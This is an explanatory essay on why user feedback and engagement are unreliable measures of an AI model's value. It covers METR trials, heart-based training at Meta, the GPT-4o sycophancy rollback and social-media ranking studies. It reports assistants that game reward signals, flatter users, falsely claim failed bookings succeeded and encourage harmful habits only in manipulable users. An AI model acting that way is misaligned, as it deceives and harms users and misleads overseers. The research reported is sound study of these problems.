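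Developers may also like AI for reasons other than speed. A participant in METR's next study compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. If AI makes work less tiring, a developer can reasonably prefer it even when the work takes longer. So although the trial shows that the developers misjudged their speed, they may still have been right to prefer using AI.

The 19% slowdown was also measured with tools from early 2025, so it is out of date as a measure of AI's value to programmers. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR believes the true saving is probably larger because the developers who most liked AI avoided the trial. Between 30% and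 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

A strong preference for a tool can therefore make it hard to test whether the tool helps. If the people who expect to benefit most refuse to give it up, even for pay, a trial can measure the benefit only for everyone else.

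In the same data, developers' judgments partly matched the benefit they got. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across the whole sample. Developers could apparently predict, to some extent, where AI would help, even though participants in the first trial had misjudged how much. Similarly, in economics, people's hypothetical choices often show how they rank options more accurately than how much they would pay for them.

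What people report also depends on what they are asked to measure. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Both answers can be honest, since a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken days but was never worth days of work. Someone rating the dashboard would miss this, because they would judge how good it was rather than whether anyone needed it.

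METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate. It examined public work by two of the people who reported very large gains in value and concluded that both had overstated them. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Respondents also said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. Nobody had to give up anything, so this figure is open to hypothetical bias. METR suggests repeating the question with some chance of taking the tools away.

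A pilot from November 2026 gave everyone AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Asking participants in such a trial to rate their assistant would let researchers compare approval with benefit for two current models, whereas a public vote between two answers doesn't record what each model helped people achieve.

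## What do users' reactions and return visits measure?

Behavioural signals, such as a thumbs-up or a return visit, come from users asking their own questions, which addresses part of the complaint against raters. How much a developer can learn from a signal depends on how much effort it takes the user and what else might explain it.

| Signal | Cost to the user | What it can show | What else might explain it |
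|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji | A click | The user liked or disliked something at that moment | Politeness, or the mood of the whole conversation |
| Copying the answer | A click that is part of the task | The user planned to do something with the text | The user wants to test it or complain about it |
| Regenerating or rephrasing | Time for another attempt | The first answer fell short | The user wants a second option |
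| Continuing | Time to write another message | The conversation is worth having | The problem is still not solved |
| Returning another day | Time, and passing up alternatives | The assistant seemed worth another try | Habit |
| Paying | Money | The whole service seems worth its price | An employer pays, or the user forgot to cancel |

Signals that require more from users, such as paying for a subscription, are closer to what economists call a revealed preference, but they are less specific. A subscriber who pays $20 after reading 300 answers has made one decision about all 300, and the payment does not show which answers led to it. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer or conversation, but it takes almost no effort and few people give one.

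In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users react in other ways much more often. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sampled 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant and found 65 clicks on "dislike" and about 15,000 cases in which users repeated or rephrased a question.

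Plentiful signals are harder to interpret. In the Google data, conversations in which developers sounded unhappy lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for happy ones and 4 for neutral ones. Anyone who counts further messages as success may therefore reward an assistant for failing to solve the problem. Part of the difference arises because longer conversations give people more chances to complain. Developers who sounded happier were also more likely to use the assistant again in the following weeks, but the correlation was only 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned.

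Some researchers look for signals that take no extra effort from the user. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 crowd workers as they questioned AI models about topics they had picked. A reward model that read only the text was 55% accurate at predicting which of two answers a worker preferred, barely better than chance. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%. But the workers had to rate the answers before they could ask another question, so the data came from people who were already comparing answers. Someone reading a single answer may move the mouse quite differently.

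### Who reacts, when and to what

Developers see only the reactions that people bother to give. For a positive reaction such as a heart,

reaction rate = share of answers users like × share of liked answers that get a reaction

Suppose users like 90% of coding answers and 60% of companionable chats, but give a heart to only one in 5,000 of the coding answers they like and one in 200 of the chats they like. Coding answers then get hearts 0.018% of the time and chats 0.3%. Judged by hearts, chats look about 17 times as good, although users like them less often.

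The second factor varies with the person. Explicit feedback takes effort, and *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation systems, cites evidence that it over-represents expressive people and that users give it more readily for entertainment than for complex tasks. The mix of people who give feedback may also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that signs of vulnerability in users became more common over that period. Users may have become more willing to confide. Or, as models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have used the rating buttons to report them, leaving a larger share of ratings from people in distress. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations.

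Timing also affects reactions. Users of Meta's assistant often give a heart as they close a conversation. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns designers that small interface changes, too, can noticeably alter how much feedback people leave and what kind.

Some users praise an assistant to steer it, and their praise is a poor measure of how well it served them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations and found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising a model for not refusing an improper request. In one collection, many users were trying to get a model to break its rules and used praise to encourage it.

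Developers can remove part of the selection problem with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant, so that both have similar users, and compare the results. But a new version can still raise the reaction rate either by giving more answers that people like or by creating more of the moments when people react.

### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried both a reward model and live tests on Meta's assistant. Its users can press and hold a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of replies get one.

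The researchers first checked whether hearts were associated with return visits. Among new users, a 10-point higher share of hearts on the first day went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down 7% lower. If half of a group would otherwise be active that week, 8% higher odds means about 52% are. The link may not be causal, because people who already like the assistant may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

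They then trained a reward model on a million replies to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. Users normally see only one reply, so the model learned from whether each reply got a heart, not from comparisons between replies. To test the model, the researchers used it to score replies from ten earlier versions of the assistant to the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried that version. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8, which is still strong. Han and colleagues caution that return visits are much harder to predict from the text of replies.

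Finally, they trained three versions of the assistant with fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, varying only the weight on the predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,100 (+9.7%) | about 1,280 (+28%) |
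| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The larger one is clear.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, but differences between scores are easier to interpret. A gap of 0.25 implies that raters would prefer the original assistant's reply about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 implies about 52%. The loss is modest for a typical reply, at least by raters' standards.

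The version with the most weight on hearts had also learned to say goodbye, using phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, it said goodbye repeatedly while the user typed gibberish. In the training data, replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often gave one as they left. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

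The reward model was not badly wrong about hearts, even though this looks like the reward hacking described earlier. Its average scores rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions, both within the margins of error of the live results. The assistant did earn more hearts, partly by creating the moments when people give them.

The farewells can explain only a little of the gain. If the extra farewells earned hearts at the old rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by about 2%, compared with the actual gain of 28%. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful without getting longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A warmer reply may benefit someone who wants company. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so the increase in hearts doesn't show that answers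 became more accurate. Han and colleagues did not report whether the people in the test came back more often.

### Ranking replies by how engaging they are

A second Meta team went back to raters. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The aim was to increase engagement, which the team measured in two ways:

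breadth = average share of the test period's days or other intervals on which a user was active

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users with any engagement

Neither depth nor breadth is sufficient alone. Suppose five people send 20 messages each and five send 2 each, so that the average depth is 11 messages. If the five light users leave, depth rises to 20 although nobody is chatting more. The drop in breadth would show that users had left.

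Most of the reward came from trained raters, who read a character's description and the conversation so far, then ranked possible replies by how engaging they were. Meta was using these stated judgments to predict how other people would behave. The raters often disagreed. In one test, a reward model trained on their rankings picked the preferred reply in 71% of pairs where all three raters agreed, up from 67% without that training. Measured against one randomly chosen rater, its accuracy rose only from 59% to 60%.

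The forecasts were still useful. After the public launch in July 2024, seven of eight new versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Both better-ranked replies and new features contributed to the increases. Letting users request images, for example, increased breadth by 1.7%.

The team tracked how often its reward model preferred a new version's replies to the previous version's, and successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12, which failed, won 70.7% on users' conversations, yet breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Its win rate of only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing had been a warning. Its replies were also full of emojis, which the team later reduced. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a danger sign and aim for 60%. These figures are based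 on one failure and a handful of successes, so another product might need different ones.

The team also trained models to predict signals from users, including whether they would give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes. It found several biases that make such models easy to exploit.

| What happens in the data | What a model may learn to reward |
|---|---|
| Users skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and click it after the final answer | Long answers in place of questions |
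| Users click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and farewells are common | Flattery |
| The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests | The type of conversation, regardless of quality |
| Users were already pleased or annoyed before the latest reply | The earlier mood, regardless of the latest reply |

Nie and colleagues therefore used these predictions only as extra scores when choosing which sampled replies to include in the training data, and did not train the assistant to optimize them directly. This is more cautious than what Han's team did, which was to give predicted hearts a small but direct weight.

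The two teams' signals can also conflict. An assistant gets hearts by ending a conversation happily, but continuations by keeping the user writing. Developers may take either as a sign of satisfaction, so their choice of signal partly determines how the assistant behaves as a companion.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had a larger failure with user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company saw the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

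The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributed the mistake to focusing "too much on short-term feedback".

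OpenAI's evidence does not show that thumbs-up data alone caused the episode, although people often describe it that way. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test in which it removed only the new reward.

There is less doubt about how the update got past the company's checks. Before release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model and looked at their clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Standard automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.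 OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive numbers and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial could not independently check the new reward, because both relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users click thumbs-up when a model agrees with them, training on those clicks makes the model more agreeable, and the model then scores better in a trial that counts clicks. The pairwise choices and usage figures were different measures, but people who enjoy agreement may also choose an agreeable model and use it more. The testers were useful partly because they judged the model by a different standard.

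OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Weighting long-term satisfaction would help with answers that please at first and disappoint later, but users who keep returning are not necessarily better off.

### Learning which users to please

An assistant trained on its users' feedback can also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored this before the GPT-4o update in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from users simulated by language models.

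In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or steal. Some users, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to give the others appropriate advice.

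Simple arithmetic shows why so few are enough. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit gains one point of reward from a gameable user and loses one from anyone else. An assistant that encouraged everybody would lose an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points per user, while one that encouraged only the gameable 2% would gain 0.02. That gain is tiny, but the other users' feedback doesn't counteract it because they never see the harmful replies.

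Developers can also miss such behaviour if they look only at averages. The assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to stop the harmful replies, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings but made it nudge users away from booking more often.

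Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the assistant usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't tailor them to one rater. A user's messages may contain the clues it needs to tailor them to that user, so feedback from real users is riskier in this respect than the pairwise judgments it might replace.

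The researchers wrote the rules for who rewarded what, so their experiments cannot establish how many real people behave like this. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude provides some evidence. It used AI classifiers to look for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the assistant might leave users holding false beliefs, making value judgments that were not really their own, or acting against their values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

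Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The same was true where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory that the assistant had endorsed. But the share was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that went against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message that the assistant drafted, often to a partner or relative, and then wrote that they regretted it. Ratings can therefore reflect a harm only if the user notices it before rating.

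Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate conversations are a self-selected group. They also did not find that Claude had learned to target anyone. In a separate test on invented conversations, they had Claude write up to 32 replies to each and kept the one scored highest by a standard Anthropic reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies, which suggests that the reward model did not favor them, as raters apparently did, or strongly penalize them.

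### What users write back

Developers continue to train on user feedback, and some now combine several signals. Hong's team, which includes researchers at Tencent, trained a reward model on positive and negative feedback from users. It recognised 72% of the answers that users had disliked, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate of 26 general models overall, and 12% for DeepSeek V3. The general models were much better at recognising answers that users had liked, so a developer who relies on an AI judge may miss many of the answers that users dislike.

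The most common fault in the negative cases was verbosity. This supports the suspicion that raters give too little weight to users' reading time.

In a written reply, a user can point out an error, say what is missing or ask for a simpler version, none of which a click can convey. Researchers disagree about how useful such comments are for training. When Liu and colleagues used them to produce better training answers, the resulting model improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the usual tests hide the benefit, because AI judges often fail to detect that an error has been fixed.

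The researchers planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. A small model that received a comment about the error fixed it 78% of the time, compared with 43% without the comment. For a larger model, the rates were 96% and 86%. In the cases where the larger model fixed the error only with the comment, the researchers asked an AI judge to compare the two revisions. The judge preferred the corrected one just 55% of the time.

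This convincingly shows that AI judges can overlook real corrections. It is less informative about ordinary users, because the same model planted each error and wrote the comment, so it had exact information about what was wrong. With comments from real conversations, the larger model addressed the complaint 89% of the time when given the comment and 70% without it. But the AI system that judged whether complaints were addressed agreed only weakly with human checks on these cases (a kappa of 0.24).

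Real comments can also express personal wishes that other users don't share. An AI model judged that 48% of the complaints would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The rest were personal, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then adding that it should be vegan. Training on that comment without the context would teach a model to give everyone vegan recipes, but a rater comparing two pasta recipes would never have known that this user needed a vegan one.

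## When does engagement diverge from users' interests?

Few users comment on an assistant's answers, but all of them decide when to stop using it and whether to come back. Developers therefore have far more data on engagement (how often, how long or how much people use a product) than on what users say about the product. High engagement can mean that a product is useful, but it can also mean that people find it hard to stop, need many steps to get what they came for, or have no better alternative.

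### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person moving through a stream of posts or videos. The platform in their model only wants to make users happy, but it sees nothing except how much they consume. Each user has two selves, and a visit goes like this:

1. The reflective self opens the app if it expects the whole visit to be worthwhile, including any time it will spend there against its wishes.
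2. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item it stays interested with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average.
3. Each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, which then moves straight to the next item before the reflective self can leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".
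4. Once the reflective self has had enough, the visit continues until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back.

Adding the two phases together gives

items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The platform can measure the first quantity but not the second. In this invented example, v is 2 and W is 1 for both products.

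| | Items wanted | Extra items | Items consumed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Product B (q = 0.5, p = 8/9) | 2 | 8 | 10 | −6 |

Average use is the same for A and B, but A's users gain from a visit and B's users lose. The example departs from the model in one way, which is that B's users must expect fewer than two extra items, because they would never open B if they foresaw all eight. Users who foresee the overrun correctly break even at worst, for example by wanting five items and consuming ten.

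A platform that keeps testing changes to increase use can push people to the point of quitting. Suppose a user wants five items and at first consumes five, for a benefit of 5. The platform then makes its content steadily harder to put down. The benefit falls to 1 at nine items and to zero at ten, and beyond ten the user quits. Until then, the platform's data show only growth. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

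They also prove that when the content that maximises use is worse for the user than other content the platform could offer, it must be more moreish, hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen even if the user has no impulsive self. Suppose an assistant could solve a problem in two messages worth 4 each, for a net benefit of (4 − 1) × 2 = 6. If it spreads the solution over ten messages worth 1.5 each, the net benefit falls to (1.5 − 1) × 10 = 5, but use is five times as high. This second problem may be the more common one in ordinary work with an assistant.

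Maximising use is close to the best policy for users when no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same. Appealing to impulse can also benefit users if more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, since use and benefit can then rise together for a while before they diverge.

The model defines what is good for the user by the reflective self's view, which is only one possible measure. It also implies that a developer should trust return visits more than time spent, because the reflective self decides whether to visit and the impulsive self only prolongs the visit. If visits get longer while fewer people come, something is probably wrong. But this argument assumes that users foresee the downsides of a visit, and the model leaves out habits, which could bring people back without much reflection.

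### What people say about their feeds

Social media feeds are the best place to test for a gap between engagement and users' interests, because platforms have long ranked posts by predicted engagement. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then judged all of these tweets in random order, saying, among other things, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

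Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. But Milli and colleagues found that participants rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, a smaller difference than we would expect if time spent reflected what people want. Participants rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. The ranking also favoured tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24).

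Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, so these figures do not show that the ranking made the feed worse as a whole. The conflict was over politics, where the ranking selected tweets that users said they wanted less.

The survey answers were also biased. A simulated feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Some participants may also have got tired, since they answered several questions about each of some twenty tweets, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

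Some kinds of engagement are better evidence of what users value than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same site in late 2024, after it had become X. They asked 715 Americans about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used an AI model to label the values that posts expressed. On average, people's values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the ranking promoted.

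Likes and reposts correlated fairly well with people's stated values (0.22 to 0.41). Replies hardly correlated with them (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. Yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The finding about replies is tentative because the data covered only 961 interactions by 149 people, and few of those were replies. If it holds, it is one more reason not to count further messages to an assistant as a success.

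### Wanting less of a product, or none of it

Milli's participants judged single tweets, so their answers can't show whether people want to spend less time on social media. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) examined this with a randomised experiment. They gave some people a temporary incentive to cut down, and the effect persisted after the incentive ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. They also let people set limits on their own future screen time, and use fell substantially, which suggests that some people had been spending more time on their phones than they wanted to.

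Using a model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems. They still put the figure at about a third in a June 2026 policy brief (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). They also found that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. Product B can keep its users only if they lack this kind of foresight. The finding also weakens the case for trusting return visits, since some people may open an app from habit without deciding that the visit is worthwhile.

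Users can still be better off on balance with an overrun of 31%. With the values from the earlier example, a person who consumes ten items, of which 3.1 are extra, loses 3.1 from the extra items and gains 6.9 from the rest, for a net gain of 3.8. The estimate is also an average, which could combine many people who use social media about as much as they want with some who use it far more than they want.

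People can also use a product willingly and still wish it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) point out that staying off a popular platform can make people worse off, such as by missing out on what friends are doing. Suppose a student's wellbeing is 0 if nobody uses a platform, −2 if everyone does, and −7 if everyone except the student does. The student would need compensation worth 5 to leave while everyone else stays, so the platform appears to provide a benefit of 5, even though the student is worse off by 2 than if nobody used it.

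Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with college students about TikTok and Instagram, using incentives to encourage honest answers. On the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, both platforms benefited their users, but the result turned negative once the researchers included the harm to non-users. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

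The student in this trap is right, even on reflection, to open the app every day, because staying away alone would be worse. The trap doesn't depend on poor self-control, so return visits would mislead a developer even if every user had perfect foresight. College students may be unusually exposed to this kind of pressure, and a private conversation with an assistant probably creates less of it than a shared feed does. It could still arise if students or employees feel they have to use AI because everyone around them does.

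Both studies depend partly on what people say. Nobody can observe today's students in a world without TikTok, so researchers have to ask what such a world would be worth to them. Researchers also have to ask people how much they expect to use social media to find out whether they foresee their own use. Economists are testing behaviour against stated valuations here, the reverse of what they did in the long dispute over contingent valuation. The stated valuations may be wrong, for instance because complaining about social media is fashionable. This makes the screen-time limits especially valuable evidence, since setting one is a choice with real effects. That choice is also consistent with the common complaint that people spend longer on social media than they would like.

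### Heavy use of chatbots

Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for similar problems in ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), they asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

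In a month-long study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and reported more compulsive use.

But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use, for example if someone having a bad month turned to ChatGPT for company. The study had no group without a chatbot, so we also can't tell from it whether participants as a whole would have been better off without one. It provides little evidence about people who chat for hours, because the average was 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28.

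The randomised part of the study had more mixed results. People given the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those given text. Among people who used it for the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. A feature that increases use is therefore not necessarily harmful. However, comparing people with equal use leaves out any harm the voice caused by making people talk for longer, and the advantages of voice shrank among heavier users.

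The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues covers far more people but cannot follow them over time. Its main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic estimates that severe disempowerment potential occurs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development.

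A developer who measured success by message count would rank many of the worst conversations among the most successful. In one group, users asked for verdicts on their partners over 15 to more than 200 exchanges, and some ended relationships based on the replies. In another, users consulted Claude over 40 to more than 300 exchanges, sometimes about whether to shower or eat first. Length alone doesn't prove harm, and a longer conversation also gives a classifier more chances to find something worrying.

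The second group also provides some evidence of conflict between the two selves. According to an AI-written summary of that group, users compulsively returned after saying they meant to act on their own. Other users seem less divided. Anthropic stresses that most people in the worrying conversations asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?", and accepted it with little resistance. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. If that wish is settled, the user's reflective self doesn't object, so a critic would have to argue that deferring is against the user's interests.

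Some users may return because they have few alternatives. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's support from other people had collapsed. In most of the rest, the user had some support, but Claude was filling gaps in it. In the model, these users have a low W, so even a mediocre conversation is worth having. Their visits are evidence that Claude is better than their alternatives that evening, but not that it is good for them in the long run.

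Visits and ratings probably don't reveal every harm. Users had apparently acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and most kept believing them. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets taking an assistant's advice may never return to say so.

### Return rates at OpenAI

Return visits have influenced which models people get. For the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that by April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company. OpenAI tested several candidates for its next GPT-4o update, and four employees said that users preferred one candidate's replies and were more likely to return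 to it each day.

OpenAI released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too eager to keep conversations going. Users had rated it higher and returned more often, even though return visits are in theory harder to distort than time spent.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it aims for "healthy engagement" and looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is probably right for most users, but an average over 800 million weekly users can hide changes in a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users, which would be 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If all of them began returning every day, the overall return rate would rise by at most 0.15 percentage points, and OpenAI would treat the increase as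 an improvement.

The pressure to raise engagement continued after the withdrawal. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to experts, safer for people in distress. Some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This is evidence of a conflict between engagement and safety, but it does not show that OpenAI gave up any safety measure to reach the target. The company was adding new safety measures at the time, including reminders to take a break.

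### The case for engagement

People do go back to things that help them. A programmer who has used an assistant for a year has seen hundreds of its answers succeed or fail, so their choice to keep using it is better evidence of its value than a first impression. Software development was the largest category in Anthropic's sample, at about 40% of conversations, and one of the least worrying. Even on social media, Allcott and colleagues estimate that more than two thirds of use has nothing to do with self-control problems.

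A second argument is that AI companies which sell subscriptions have better incentives than social media companies. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains, social media platforms earn money by capturing attention for advertisers, so they gain from every extra minute of use. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns no more when a subscriber stays up late chatting, but it needs the subscriber to renew, so it has a reason to care whether the product still seems worthwhile a month later.

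This is a real advantage, but people also pay for things they depend on. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Replika, an app for creating AI companions, began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. A subscription rewards the company for keeping such users whether or not the app is good for them. Removing the advertisers also wouldn't solve the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, because the platform in their model isn't trying to make money and goes wrong by misinterpreting what people do.

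The third argument is that surveys, the alternative to engagement, may be worse. Few people answer them, and those who do may be tired or trying to look good, whereas a return visit at least takes some of the user's time. Engagement and surveys may also agree more over longer periods than critics expect. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who concluded that using survey answers to rank content can increase the share of users who stay. If so, part of the problem is measuring engagement over minutes or days.

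Taken together, the model and the evidence suggest where a developer can rely on engagement.

| Better evidence of benefit | Weaker evidence of benefit |
|---|---|
| The user can check the result before coming back | The harm appears much later, or the user never notices it |
| The task has a natural end | The conversation can go on indefinitely |
| The user has good alternatives | Isolation or other people's use keeps the user there |
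| The developer counts returns with new tasks | The developer counts minutes or messages |

Engagement serves a user's interests when, for example, a bookkeeper gets a working spreadsheet formula in one message and returns the next week with a different problem. It diverges from those interests when a lonely person asks an assistant each evening whether a former partner still loves them. That person will send far more messages than the bookkeeper and may give more of the answers a thumbs-up.

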